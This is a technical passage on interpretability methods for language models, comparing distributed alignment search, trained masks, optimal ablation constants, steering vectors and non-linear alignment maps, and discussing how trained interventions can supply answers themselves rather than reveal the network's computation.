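DAS has the highest average in every column, but a higher average does not always mean that training found something static methods missed. For the answer letter, whole-state patching already scores 100% at the best layer, so training could not improve on it there. DAS has a higher average because it can also separate the letter from the position at layers where the state holds both. In Gemma-2, DAS scores 97% at its best layer, slightly below the 100% from whole-state patching.

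The position looks like a stronger case. At their best layers, DAS reaches 91%, the mask over neurons 73% and the full vector 68%. The mask had the same labels as DAS, so its basis may well explain the gap. But this dataset has only 110 training questions and 50 in each test set, so the mask may have had too little data. The easy part of ARC, a set of school science questions, has the same two variables and 1,188 questions in each test set. There, DAS and the mask are almost level in Llama-3.1, at 84% and 82%, although DAS leads by 88% to 80% in Gemma-2. In Qwen-2.5, even the full vector gets 99% for the position on the small dataset. Directions may help to isolate this variable in some models, but probably by less than the large gap in the table suggests.

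Sparse autoencoders learn their features without counterfactual labels, and these features do worse than plain neurons in almost every column of the results table. Mueller and colleagues conclude that the features are no better than neurons for locating known variables. They used publicly available autoencoders and did not tune any of the methods exhaustively, so other autoencoders might do better.

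For addition, the variable is the carry from the ones to the tens. With 17 + 25 as the base and 30 + 47 as the source, swapping the carry should change the answer from 42 to 32, because the source has no carry. At the best layer in Llama-3.1, DAS gets 65% right, compared with 58% for the mask over neurons. In Gemma-2, DAS gets 35%, the same as swapping the full vector, and all three masks score higher, at 43% or 44%. Mueller and colleagues consider the Gemma-2 results no better than chance and see only faint signs of success in Llama-3.1, perhaps because only Llama-3.1 reads a multi-digit number as one token. They acknowledge that these models may have no carry variable, so the higher DAS score in Llama-3.1 doesn't yet show that DAS found one.

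In GPT-2, the researchers searched four attention heads for two variables in the names task, the position of the giver's name and the name itself. They measured the squared error between the logit difference the causal model predicts and the one the network produces, so lower is better. For the name, DAS had an error of 2.08, compared with 2.35 for a mask over neurons and 2.82 for whole heads. For the position, DAS and the neuron mask were nearly equal, at 2.20 and 2.22.

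### RAVEL: changing one attribute and keeping the rest

The last three columns of the table come from RAVEL (Resolving Attribute–Value Entanglements in Language Models), a dataset about cities. Its prompts are sentences to be completed with a city's continent, country or language, such as "Paris is on the continent of". The task is difficult because an intervention has to change one attribute without changing the others.

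Suppose the source prompt is about Tokyo, the base prompt is about Paris, and the researcher swaps the country. If the base prompt asks for the country, the answer should become Japan. If it asks for the continent, the answer should still be Europe. Half of the base prompts ask about the swapped attribute and half about another. The source prompts are either questions about a different attribute or random Wikipedia sentences that mention the city, so a swap cannot just copy over an answer to the base prompt's question.

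Whole-state patching cannot pass this test at any site. If it transfers everything about Tokyo, it gets the first kind of pair right and the second kind wrong. Doing nothing gives the opposite result, so both strategies score near 50%. Patching the full vector averages between 45% and 53% across the two models tested. Scoring well above that requires a part of the state that carries one attribute without the others, and a whole-state swap cannot show that such a part exists.

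DAS finds such a part, but it is often imperfect. At its best layer in Llama-3.1, DAS scores 83% for the continent and only 64% for the country. A score of 64% could mean that the swap preserves every answer that should stay the same but changes the country in only 28% of the cases where it should.

The free choice of basis explains only part of this success. The mask over neurons also beats whole-state patching, and at the best layers DAS leads the mask by only 3 to 6 points in Llama-3.1. In Gemma-2, DAS leads by 14 points for the continent and 12 for the language, but by 2 for the country. So static patching fell short on RAVEL mainly because it copied the whole state instead of a part chosen with the help of labels.

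### Methods that beat DAS

The only team in the shared task's causal variable track submitted two extensions of DAS. One passes the features through a tanh function, which maps each number to a value between −1 and 1. The other adds a small MLP before the tanh. In Llama-3.1, both clearly outperformed DAS on the RAVEL attributes.

| Method | Continent | Country | Language |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 75 (83) | 58 (64) | 63 (70) |
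| With tanh | 84 (89) | 70 (79) | 72 (79) |
| With MLP and tanh | 83 (89) | 70 (78) | 72 (79) |

At the best layer for the country, the gain over DAS is 15 points, which is more than DAS gained over the full vector. Extra parameters do not explain this gain, because the version with the MLP has more parameters than the version with tanh alone but scores no higher.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* reports that the team used the MLP only during training, so the result may not mean that the country has a non-linear form in Llama-3.1 that a rotation cannot isolate. If the swap in the final test was an ordinary linear one, DAS could in principle have found it too, and the MLP merely helped the optimiser reach a better solution. In that case, rotations can do better than the 64% DAS scored in MIB, which would fit with Mueller and colleagues' limited tuning.

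The organisers are more worried about the opposite error, that a sufficiently flexible method may learn the variable itself instead of finding it in the network. They ask for further controls before anyone treats these gains as discoveries about the model. RAVEL requires interventions to leave other attributes unchanged, which makes a crude shortcut harder but does not rule one out.

The gains on multiple-choice questions were much smaller. For the position of the right option in Llama-3.1, the version with the MLP raised the score at the best layer from 91% to 94%. For the carry, the team submitted only the version with tanh, which did no better than DAS. It averaged 53% and scored the same 65% at the best layer. These results do not support the idea that Llama-3.1 represents the carry in a non-linear form that DAS cannot find.

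## What else can be trained besides a subspace?

DAS trains a set of directions and takes the new values along them from a source run. Training can also determine which parts of a network to keep, what to replace a removed part with, and what to add to a state to change the network's behaviour. In the last two cases, the optimiser sets the inserted values, so it can supply the answer more directly than in DAS.

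### Masks that choose which parts to keep

A trained mask gives every part of the network a gate between 0, which removes the part, and 1, which keeps it. Training optimises all the gates together, whereas exact patching removes one part at a time.

As with the boundaries in Boundless DAS, training needs values that can change gradually. Cao, Sanh and Rush (2021), in *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks*, therefore use a random gate z with one trained parameter, θ:

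s = σ((log(u/(1 − u)) + θ)/β), with u drawn at random between 0 and 1

z = min(1, max(0, 1.2s − 0.1))

The second line stretches s to the range from −0.1 to 1.1 and clips the result to between 0 and 1, so the gate is often exactly 0 or 1. With β = 2/3 and θ = 0, it is fully closed in 17% of draws, fully open in another 17%, and partly open in the rest. At θ = 4 it is fully open in 92% of draws, and at θ = −4 it is fully closed in 92%. The random draws make it harder for the optimiser to settle on a half-open gate.

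The loss has two terms:

L = loss on the task + λ · (average probability that a gate is above 0)

The second term penalises every open gate, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Cao and colleagues keep λ at zero for the first quarter of training, so that the optimiser can find a good solution before it has to find one with few open gates. *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization* (2025) uses the same gates and loss, and applies a threshold at the end to turn each gate into a 0 or 1.

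In subnetwork probing, Cao and colleagues train gates on the weights of BERT. This changes weights rather than intervening on activations, but closing the gates on all of a neuron's outgoing weights has the same effect as setting the neuron to zero. The number of gates depends on how many weights share one. BERT has 72 weight matrices of 768 × 768, so there are 72 gates if each matrix gets one, 55,296 if each neuron does (their usual choice), and about 42 million if each weight does. They also train a small classifier on top, because BERT alone has no output for tasks such as labelling parts of speech.

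Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, put the gates on the connections between components. A component reads the residual stream, and each earlier component's contribution to it is one connection, or edge. With gates, the input to component i becomes

Σ_j [z_ji y_j + (1 − z_ji) ỹ_j]

where y_j is component j's output on the real prompt and ỹ_j its output on a corrupted prompt, for example one with other names. Closing a gate is therefore an interchange intervention on a single connection. The loss is the KL divergence between the next-token probabilities of the circuit and those of the full network, which is zero when they are identical. A further term pushes the share of closed gates towards a target that rises during training. The method needs no labels, because the network's own output is the target.

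Bhaskar and colleagues compared edge pruning with two untrained methods on GPT-2 Small. ACDC tests edges one by one and removes those whose removal hardly changes the output. Edge attribution patching uses the gradient estimates described earlier. The task was to name the right person in sentences built from 30 templates, with 96.6% of the edges removed.

| Method | KL, 200 examples | Time | KL, 100,000 examples | Time |
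|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.92 | 5.2 hours | not run | not run |
| Edge attribution patching | 3.47 | 21 seconds | 3.78 | 3.4 hours |
| Edge pruning | 0.25 | 46 minutes | 0.20 | 51 minutes |

A circuit that chose between the two names at random would score 0.69, so only edge pruning found a useful circuit at this size. The methods' scores were much closer on simpler tasks, with a single template or only "he" and "she" as answers. The attribution baseline was also a basic version, and a refined one did at least as well as a trained mask in the benchmark by Mueller and colleagues, so training is probably less necessary than the gap in the table suggests.

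Edge pruning also works on larger models. In CodeLlama-13B, which has 3,872,820 edges by this count, it kept 1,041 for a task on evaluating expressions such as "(not False) and True". The circuit got 79% of the answers right, compared with 82% for the full model, and its answers matched the full model's on 90% of the prompts. Each run took about 35 hours on 32 H100 GPUs.

But training does not produce the same circuit every time. When Bhaskar and colleagues repeated the training on GPT-2 from 12 random starts, the circuits were almost equally faithful, yet most pairs shared only 50–70% of the edges that appeared in either circuit. If two such circuits are the same size, about a fifth to a third of the edges in each are missing from the other. Finding an edge in one trained circuit is therefore weak evidence that the network depends on it.

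### Masks on networks that have learned nothing

A mask can do more than uncover what a network already computes, even though it never writes a new value into the network. *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets* (Zhou, Lan and colleagues, 2019) applied masks to networks whose weights were still at their random starting values. The masked networks recognised 86% of the handwritten digits in MNIST and 41% of the small photographs in CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 10% on both.

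Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2019), in *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, trained a network by selecting among its random weights without changing them. They gave each weight a score, adjusted the scores by gradient descent, and used only the highest-scoring 30% of weights in each layer. In an image network with 69 million random weights, the resulting subnetwork reached 73.3% accuracy on ImageNet, a dataset of photographs in 1,000 classes. This matched a conventionally trained network with about as many weights as the subnetwork. With all the random weights in place, the output is noise, so the accuracy came entirely from selecting weights. In *Slot Machines* (2021), a network trained only by selecting one of two fixed random values for each connection reached 97.0% accuracy on MNIST.

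Selection can do this because there are so many subnetworks to choose from. A choice of 30% of 69 million weights takes about 61 million bits to specify, more than enough to store a good image classifier. The masks used to explain language models have far less room. The choice of 1,041 edges out of 3,872,820 takes about 14,000 bits, and the gates on BERT's neurons can hold at most 55,296. Even so, 14,000 bits could in principle store the true-or-false answer to every one of the 3,840 expressions on which Bhaskar and colleagues trained the CodeLlama mask. Testing on new expressions rules out plain memorisation, but training may still have assembled a rule for the task from parts that the full network uses differently.

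Cao and colleagues measured this contribution directly by training the same masks on two altered versions of BERT, one with its layers reset to random values and one with its word embeddings reset as well. They compared the masks with a common kind of probe, a small MLP with about 1.2 million parameters that reads BERT's final states.

| Task | Method | Trained BERT | Layers reset | Everything reset |
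|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | Mask | 93.4 | 87.5 | 71.5 |
| | MLP probe | 90.3 | 86.5 | 69.2 |
| Sentence structure | Mask | 86.9 | 54.3 | 39.8 |
| | MLP probe | 76.7 | 54.1 | 42.8 |
| Names of people, places and organisations | Mask | 87.9 | 68.1 | 30.8 |
| | MLP probe | 84.8 | 69.4 | 53.3 |

According to the abstract, the mask scores higher than the MLP on the trained model and lower on random ones. It does score higher on the trained model for all three tasks, but it scores lower on random models in only three of the six comparisons, and just one of those differences is large. The mask is therefore the better detector here, and it is not clearly worse at learning a task on its own.

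The drop from one column to the next is more informative than the comparison with the MLP. A mask on randomly reset layers still labels 87.5% of the parts of speech correctly, so a score of 93.4% is weak evidence about what BERT's layers learned. Much of the reset model's accuracy comes from the word embeddings, since a word by itself often determines its part of speech, and the trained classifier contributes too. For sentence structure, resetting the layers lowers the mask's score by more than 30 points, which is much better evidence that the mask found something in the trained layers. The location of the surviving weights also supports this, since they concentrate in different layers for different tasks in trained BERT but spread evenly over all layers in the reset model.

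### Constants that stand in for a removed part

Masks leave open what should replace a removed part. The usual choices are zero, the part's average value over many inputs (a fitted constant), and its value on another input picked at random. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, train the replacement instead. Their constant a* is the same for every input and minimises the average difference between the changed and the unchanged network:

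a* = the a that minimises the average of loss(output with the part set to a, original output)

Training starts from the average value and improves it by gradient descent. For one MLP layer of GPT-2 Small, this means training 768 numbers. Mueller and colleagues use the same method in their benchmark, with at most 1,000 steps.

Li and Janson justify the method by separating two kinds of damage. Replacing a part's output with any constant deletes the part's information about the particular input, and researchers want to measure that loss. But a badly chosen constant also feeds false information to the later layers, which Li and Janson call spoofing. Such a constant can make the network process the input as if it were a different one, or put the later layers into a state that no real input produces.

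A made-up example shows how the two differ. Suppose a component outputs a number h, which is 6, 8, 12 or 14 equally often, and the later layers add (h − 10)² to the output. This term is either 4 or 16. The damage is the squared difference between the changed and the original output, averaged over inputs.

| Replacement for h | Term that the later layers compute | Damage |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 100 | 8,136 |
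| The average, 10 | 0 | 136 |
| Value from a random input | 4 or 16 | 72 |
| Best constant, 6.84 or 13.16 | 10 | 36 |

Once h is gone, the later layers can't know whether the term should be 4 or 16, and the best they can do is to settle in the middle, at 10. The unavoidable cost of that is 36, and everything above 36 comes from the replacement. Zero and the average lead to terms of 100 and 0, which no real input would give. A value from a random input always gives a plausible term, but half the time it is the wrong one. The best constant is itself a number that the component never outputs, and there are two of them. (The slope of the damage is exactly zero at the average, so a search that started there would also need a small push.)

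Li and Janson found similar differences in GPT-2 Small when they replaced one attention head or MLP layer at a time on the task of naming the right person. For the median component, the trained constant caused 11% as much damage as zero, 33% as much as the average, and 18% as much as random values. If they are right, about two thirds of the damage researchers measure when they insert an average is unrelated to the information the component carries.

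The constant was trained to minimise damage, so the lower damage is not evidence in itself. A comparison with counterfactual prompts is better evidence. These prompts have the same wording but different names, so a value copied from one fits the rest of the sentence. The trained constant ranked the components in nearly the same order as this static method, with a rank correlation of 0.91, compared with 0.83 for both the average and the random values and 0.59 for zero.

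Li and Janson also trained masks and constants together to find circuits. When they kept 1,000 edges, trained constants brought the circuit's output 32% closer to the full network's than counterfactual values did, and 62% closer than averages did. Other researchers had already worked out a circuit for this task by hand. With trained constants, it looked nearly as good as the best circuit of its size, with a gap of 29%. With the other replacements, the search found smaller circuits with about 85% less damage. Li and Janson take this as a sign that the older replacements made a good circuit look bad, which is plausible given how much work went into the circuit. The constants may also have made up for what the hand-made circuit lacked.

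A constant is the same for every sentence, so it can't carry information about which of two names is right. But it can change how the rest of the network works, for instance by keeping a later component in a state where it takes over the job of identifying the name. Li and Janson acknowledge that their method may bring out mechanisms the network did not use before. They consider this unlikely for complex tasks, because keeping many idle mechanisms would waste capacity. The masked random networks are some reason to doubt this, because they contained useful subnetworks that training had not put there.

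The method also changes the picture of where a model stores facts. In causal tracing, researchers add noise to the subject of a sentence such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of", then restore one component and measure how much of the probability of "Paris" returns. Li and Janson replaced the noise with a trained constant and tested the result on held-out sentences in GPT-2-XL. Restoring attention layers 30 to 34 at the last token recovered 42.6% of the lost probability, compared with 20.2% under noise. This higher peak is partly a product of the training, because they trained a separate constant for each restored part to maximise the recovered probability. For stretches of layers centred on layers 15 to 23, average recovery fell from 7.0% under noise to 1.7%. This drop is harder to attribute to the training, which pushed recovery up. These layers may have seemed to contribute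 because noise, unlike a constant, leaves traces of the subject in the sentence.

### Vectors and scalars that change behaviour

Constants overwrite a state, whereas a steering vector adds something to it. The usual fitted version is a difference of means.

Stoehr, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Activation Scaling for Steering and Interpreting Language Models*, compared trained vectors with a much more restricted intervention, which only makes existing states longer, shorter or negative:

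vector: h′ = h + βv

scalar: h′ = h(1 + βα)

Each layer and token position has its own vector v or scalar α, and β controls the direction of the change. In GPT-2-XL, which has 48 layers and states of 1,600 numbers, a 19-token prompt requires 1,459,200 parameters for the vectors and 912 for the scalars.

One of their tasks has prompts such as "The capital of Germany is Paris. Q: What is the capital of Germany? A:". The intervention should make the model prefer "Berlin" when β = 1 and "Paris" when β = −1. Stoehr and colleagues add up how far the logits fall short of this in the two cases:

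shortfall = max(0, wrong₊ − right₊ + m) + max(0, right₋ − wrong₋ + m)

Here right₊ is the logit of the correct answer when β = 1, wrong₋ is the logit of the incorrect answer when β = −1, and the other terms follow the same pattern. The safety margin is m. The full loss adds a penalty on the KL divergence from the original output, to preserve the probabilities of unrelated tokens, and a penalty on the absolute values of the parameters, which pushes most of them to zero.

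In a third version, the scalar α depends on the state. The researchers train one vector g per layer, and α is the dot product of g with the state scaled to length one. This version also works on prompts of other lengths. The table gives the average shortfall in GPT-2 Small without the margin, so 0 means the intervention always succeeds.

| Intervention | Training prompts | New prompts, same wording | New wording |
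|---|---|---|---|
| Scalars | 0.99 | 1.57 | 2.66 |
| Vectors | 0.06 | 0.12 | 2.16 |
| Scalars computed from the state | 0.11 | 0.30 | 2.10 |

With these settings, the vectors do far better than the scalars on the wording they were trained on, but most of that advantage disappears when the wording changes. Stoehr and colleagues also tried many combinations of the penalties and found that vectors and scalars each supplied about half of the best compromises between changing the answer and leaving other tokens alone. The scalars needed far fewer changes to the network.

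On a single prompt, a trained vector could write "Paris" into the last state. It can't do this for a set of prompts about different countries, because it is the same for all of them, so it must affect whether the model outputs the capital stored in its weights or the one in the prompt. This makes success on new countries much more informative than success on one sentence. A scalar can't write an answer for even one prompt unless the state already points towards or away from that answer, which limits what the trained numbers can contribute. Training also wasn't strictly necessary in the paper's worked example. Scores from ordinary activation patching, used as scalars and adjusted only in overall strength, also reversed the answer, and did so again for another country.

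Representation fine-tuning, or ReFT, gives the optimiser more freedom. It takes the formula for a DAS swap and replaces the source run's values with a learned function of the state itself:

h′ = h + Rᵀ(Wh + c − Rh)

In ReFT, R picks out k directions, as in DAS, and W and c determine the new values along them. For a state of d numbers, this takes k(2d + 1) parameters at each site, or 32,772 for four directions in a state of 4,096. ReFT is meant to adapt a model with few trained parameters, so it uses the ordinary fine-tuning loss, the cross-entropy with the desired text. The intervention can use W to read any property that is linearly present in the state, even one that later layers ignore, and write it along a direction that they do use. This can create a connection that the network never had, which helps in adapting a model but is a serious problem if the goal is to explain it.

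*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark built on two Gemma-2 models, compares fitted and trained directions at detecting a concept in a text and steering the model to write about it. A one-dimensional form of ReFT, which is trained for its effect on the model's output, steered considerably better than a difference of means, but the difference of means was among the best methods for detection. Asking for the concept in the prompt steered better than any of these directions.

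### Is a trained vector unique?

Training can produce many different vectors from the same prompts, whereas the difference of means is fixed. When Stoehr and colleagues trained their vectors five times on the same prompt, the vectors pointed in different directions each time. The pattern of where in the network the states grew or shrank was more stable, so the location of a trained change may be a better guide to the network than its direction.

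*Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models*, a 2024 forum post, adds a vector of fixed length at an early layer and trains it to change the activations at a later layer as much as possible, without labels or a target behaviour. Each random start can lead to a different vector, and the author often forces new vectors to be orthogonal to earlier ones to find more behaviours. Many vectors only make the model rephrase its answer, but some have a consistent effect. One vector, trained on a single arithmetic prompt in a small Qwen model, made the model write out its reasoning and raised its accuracy on other problems of the same type from 11% to 63%.

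The post argues that if a vector has an unusually large effect for its length, its direction must matter to the later layers, and notes that random vectors of the same length do very little. This is good evidence that the later layers are sensitive to the direction, but it doesn't show that the network's activations ever move along it on ordinary inputs. The post acknowledges that some of these directions may be meaningful only on unusual inputs.

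A follow-up post from the same year, *I found >800 orthogonal "write code" steering vectors*, makes it difficult to maintain that a single direction controls whether the model writes code. Suppose there were such a direction, g, and the effect of adding a vector v were proportional to g·v. The squared cosines between g and any set of orthogonal vectors add up to at most 1, so with 800 vectors they average at most 1/800, which corresponds to a cosine of about 0.035. A typical vector in the set would then have under 4% of the effect of g at the same length. A random vector in a space of 2,000 dimensions typically has a cosine of about 0.022, not much less, and random vectors hardly change the output. A more likely explanation is that the later layers are non-linear enough to turn many different disturbances into the same behaviour.

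Any of the 800 vectors will do if the goal is only to make the model write code. But because so many vectors work, finding one is almost no evidence about which direction the model normally uses when it writes code.

The same difference in aims affects how much a successful result counts. A steering vector is meant to change behaviour, so it succeeds if it works on new prompts without damaging the model's other abilities, even if everything that made it work came from the optimiser. An explanation is about the network as it was before anyone added a vector, so whatever the optimiser contributed has to be discounted. Stoehr and colleagues treat a successful intervention as necessary for interpreting a component but not sufficient, since changes elsewhere in the model may work just as well.

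## Can the trained part supply the answer by itself?

The trained part can supply the answer by itself, and researchers have produced perfect scores this way on networks with random weights. In a leak, information about the wanted output enters through the intervention, and the researcher mistakes it for the network's own computation. The trained parameters may memorise the labels of the training pairs. The swap may copy an answer that the source run has already computed, although the hypothesis was about an earlier variable. If the intervention recodes the state with a flexible function before swapping, that function may do the task itself.

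### Memorising the labels

How much an intervention can memorise depends on how much it can vary between pairs. One-dimensional DAS uses the same direction for every pair and takes only one number from each source. To memorise arbitrary yes-or-no labels for a given base, training would have to find a direction along which all the "yes" sources lie on one side and all the "no" sources on the other.

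The trained part can supply the answer by itself only for a limited number of sources. In a space of d dimensions, a single direction can usually separate up to about 2d randomly placed points with arbitrary labels, and almost never many more. This limit is about 1,500 sources for the smallest GPT-2 and about 8,200 for Alpaca. The later layers must also respond to the direction in the right way, which lowers the limit further. A single direction trained on 20,000 different sources is therefore unlikely to have memorised them, but the 57 names in the pronoun experiment are well within the limit. Swapping more directions raises the limit, since each one transfers another number.

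A second network that takes each pair as its input has much more room. It can recognise individual prompts and treat each of them differently. *HyperDAS* uses such a network, called a hypernetwork because its output sets the parameters of another operation. Its inputs are a description such as "the country of a city", a base prompt ("Vienna is in") and a source prompt ("I love Paris"). It can also attend to the language model's states at every layer of both runs. From all this it computes two things:

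- which tokens to pair, here the last piece of "Vienna" with "Paris"
- a vector v, which reflects a shared set of trained directions and so turns them into a subspace for this particular pair

The rest is an ordinary interchange intervention in that subspace, after which the model should continue with "France".

In Llama-3 8B, the subspace has 128 of the state's 4,096 dimensions. Plain DAS would have 128 × 3,968 = 507,904 free numbers for a subspace of this size, with the same values used for all pairs. The hypernetwork can also choose a new v for each pair, which gives it as many as 4,095 more free numbers each time. A high score therefore shows only that some subspace works for each pair, whereas a high score for DAS would show that one subspace works for all of them.

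This freedom allows a shortcut on RAVEL, a dataset about changing one attribute of an entity, such as a city, while keeping the rest. The hypernetwork is given the name of the attribute to change, and it can read from the base run which attribute the prompt asks about. It could swap everything if the two match and nothing if they differ. That would give the right answer on every pair, even if the model had no separate representation of that attribute. *HyperDAS* warns of this trivial solution and masks the base prompt to prevent it.

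Other parts of the design also restrict the hypernetwork. It can't write a value of its own, because the new values have to come from the source state, and at test time each base token can receive values from only one source token. *HyperDAS* reports the best results on RAVEL at the time, but it raises the concern that powerful methods may inject information into a model instead of interpreting it, and that with too much power "we run the risk of false-positive signals".

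### Copying a finished answer

Testing on new inputs usually exposes memorised labels, but it can miss a copied answer, because the source run computes a new answer each time. Whether copying gives the right label depends on which input pairs the researcher uses.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025), a philosophical paper on what it means for a system to implement an algorithm, describes a small circuit that illustrates the problem. The circuit solves the puzzle about two pairs of objects, where the answer is "true" if both pairs match or neither does. It has two internal variables, where D₁ is true if the first pair matches and D₂ is already the final answer. The last step passes D₂ to the output, and nothing uses D₁.

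Suppose a researcher believes that the circuit separately computes whether each pair matches, then compares the two results. To test for the first result, the researcher takes a base in which both pairs match and tries four sources.

| First pair in the source | Second pair in the source | Counterfactual label | Output after swapping D₁ | Output after swapping D₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| matches | matches | true | true | true |
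| differs | matches | false | true | false |
| matches | differs | true | true | false |
| differs | differs | false | true | true |

Swapping D₂ copies the source's answer. In the first two rows, the source and the base agree on the second pair, so the source's answer is also the counterfactual label. A researcher who used only such sources would get an IIA of 100% and wrongly conclude that D₂ holds the result for the first pair. The swap gives the wrong output in the last two rows, so the IIA over all four is 50%, no better than guessing.

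So the test pairs, like the training pairs for the two-neuron network, must vary everything else the answer depends on. In Wu and colleagues' pronoun experiment, the label is always the pronoun from the source run, so a swap made after the model has computed "she" would score just as well as one that transfers the gender of the name. The prompts about Spain and Italy have the same weakness when both are about capitals. A better source for the prompt about Spain's capital is "The language of Italy is", because transferring the country should still give "Rome", while copying the answer gives "Italian".

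Patching the whole state just before the output always copies the answer, even without training. But if the training pairs don't penalise copying, it reduces the loss as much as swapping the right variable does, so training doesn't favour the swap.

### Computing the answer during the swap

The same circuit can pass on all four rows if the intervention uses a more general alignment map. An alignment map is an invertible function that turns a state into the coordinates to be swapped. In DAS it is a rotation, but here it can be any invertible function.

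The researcher can keep D₁ and replace D₂ with a new coordinate E, which is true exactly when D₁ and D₂ are equal. E is then true exactly when the second pair matches. The researcher copies D₁ from the source, leaves E alone, and converts back by setting D₂ to true exactly when D₁ and E are equal. In the last row of the table, D₁ becomes false and E stays true, so D₂ becomes false, which is the correct label. The other three rows also get the correct label.

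The alignment map compares the two results when it converts E back to D₂. The circuit's last step only passes D₂ on, although it now seems to make the comparison itself, as the hypothesis says it does.

A rotation can't do this. Write true as 1 and false as −1, and let a = (a₁, a₂) be a direction of length one. In the last row, the base state is (1, 1) and the source state is (−1, 1), and the partial swap along a changes D₂ to

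1 − 2a₁a₂

This would have to be negative, which is impossible because a₁a₂ is at most ½ for a direction of length one. Swapping both dimensions doesn't help either, because that copies the source's answer.

### The theorem: any algorithm fits any network

The recoding in this example used a single logical comparison. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, show how far the same idea goes when nothing limits the alignment map. They prove that any network that solves a task can then be aligned perfectly with any algorithm for that task, provided that five assumptions hold:

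- It is possible to list the inputs one by one. This is true of texts and digital images.
- No two inputs produce the same state in any layer, where "state" means the activations of the whole layer.
- From every layer, the network can still reach every answer. For each answer, some state makes the later layers choose it without a tie.
- The network is large enough to give each variable of the algorithm its own neuron, in the right order, with at least one neuron left over in each layer.
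- The network gives the right answer on every unmodified run.

Sutter and colleagues argue that these conditions are mild. They prove that the second holds with probability one for transformers with random initial weights, if one ignores rounding. In the small network they trained on the equality puzzle, no two of 1,280,000 inputs produced the same state in any of ten repetitions. The third condition can fail in theory because a language model's last layer may be too narrow to make every token the most likely one, but they cite evidence that this rarely matters in practice.

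The idea of the proof is easiest to follow with four prompts. Prompts 1 to 4 ask, in order, for the capital of Spain, the capital of Italy, the language of Spain and the language of Italy. The alignment map gives their states the coordinates (1, 1), (2, 2), (3, 3) and (4, 4), so either coordinate alone identifies the prompt.

If the first prompt is the base and the fourth is the source, swapping the first coordinate gives (4, 1), which no unmodified run produces. The map must turn (4, 1) back into a state, but its behaviour on the four real states doesn't determine which one. The proof therefore uses a map that sends (4, 1) to a state from which the later layers output the counterfactual label.

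If the hypothesis is that the first coordinate holds the country, the label is "Rome", and the map returns a state that produces that answer. If the hypothesis is that it holds the relation, the label is "Spanish", and a different map returns a state that produces that one. An absurd algorithm that answers all four prompts correctly but gives "Tokyo" after every mismatched swap would fit equally well, because the map in effect stores the label for each of the twelve mixed coordinate pairs.

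The full proof does the same for an endless list of inputs, layer by layer. There are enough real numbers to give every state its own value in every coordinate. The construction uses each assumption. Because no two inputs share a state, that value identifies the input. The spare neuron preserves the identity of the base after the swap, and the third assumption guarantees a suitable state to return to. The network has to solve the task because the map doesn't affect an unmodified run.

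A rotation can't store such a table, so the theorem doesn't apply to ordinary DAS. The theorem also doesn't show whether an optimiser could find one of these maps. Sutter and colleagues call the construction an extreme form of overfitting because it requires complete information about the network and its states.

### Perfect scores from untrained networks

To find out what training achieves in practice, Sutter and colleagues compared three kinds of alignment map. The identity map leaves the state unchanged, so the search can only choose which neurons to swap. The linear map is an orthogonal matrix, as in DAS. The non-linear map is a reversible network, or RevNet, a standard design that splits a state into two halves, x₁ and x₂, and changes each by a trained function of the other:

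y₁ = x₁ + F(x₂)

y₂ = x₂ + G(y₁)

Subtracting G(y₁) from y₂ gives x₂, and subtracting F(x₂) from y₁ then gives x₁. So the map has an exact inverse no matter how complicated F and G are, and stacking more of these layers makes the map more flexible.

They first repeated the equality experiment from the original DAS paper on a three-layer network with 16 neurons per layer. They trained each map on 1,280,000 swaps and tested it on 10,000 others. With the linear map, IIA for the two equalities fell from the first layer to the third, as it had in the original paper. This fall had seemed to show where the network forms its answer, but it disappeared with a ten-layer RevNet, which gave close to perfect IIA in every layer.

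The researchers then applied the maps to the same network before training. With the most complex RevNet, IIA exceeded 80% in the first layer. The test objects were new random vectors, so the score can't come from memorised training pairs. Since the network had not learned to compare anything, the RevNet must have learned much of the comparison itself.

The RevNet still failed for the causal model that stores the identity of the first object. Its IIA stayed at about 50%, and even on the 1,280,000 training swaps it never exceeded 55%. But when the researchers trained it on only 1,000 swaps, it scored over 99% on them. This is clearly memorisation, and it shows that a RevNet of this size can store a small table of labels but not a large one.

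The trained network also makes this variable hard to recover. In its third layer, the closest two states with the same values for both equalities are about 45 times closer together than the closest two with different values, compared with only about two times for the raw inputs. So most of the information about which objects the network received has shrunk to tiny differences between states.

Another experiment used networks with a known internal structure. The task has three pairs of objects, and the answer is "true" if the middle pair and at least one outer pair match. One algorithm checks whether the middle and first pairs both match and whether the middle and last pairs both match, then returns "true" if either check succeeds. The other checks whether either outer pair matches, then combines that result with whether the middle pair matches. Sutter and colleagues used interchange intervention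 training to build one of these algorithms into a network's second layer, then tested for both.

With a linear map, the built-in algorithm reached a practically perfect IIA at that layer in both networks, while the other algorithm scored about 0.75 in the first and 0.65 in the second. With a RevNet, the difference almost disappeared in the first network, and both algorithms scored perfectly in the second. So the researchers could identify the right algorithm from its IIA with the linear map, but not with the RevNet. This is stronger evidence than the comparison between layers, because the researchers knew in advance which algorithm was right.

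The largest experiments used Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters. The task was again to name the person who receives something, such as "Juana" after "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". The hypothesised variable records whether the giver is the first or the second person named. Swapping in its value from a source sentence with the other order should make the model choose the other name in the base sentence. The researchers trained the map on a million swaps at the middle layer, each of which replaced half of the coordinates.

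Only the two larger models learned the task, but with a RevNet, IIA was 100% for all four sizes while the weights were still random. After full training, IIA was lower for the two smaller models, possibly because late training had made their states too similar to one another.

These untrained models can't do the task, so they violate the theorem's last assumption. That assumption matters on unmodified runs, where the alignment map has no effect. The IIA in this experiment counts only modified runs, where the map can supply whatever the model lacks.

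The researchers also tracked the scores during training of the model with 410 million parameters. The model began to learn the task at around step 3,000. An eight-layer RevNet had a nearly perfect IIA from the beginning, so its score didn't show when the model started learning. RevNets with one or two layers reached a perfect score only later in training. The linear map's IIA followed the model's accuracy much more closely.

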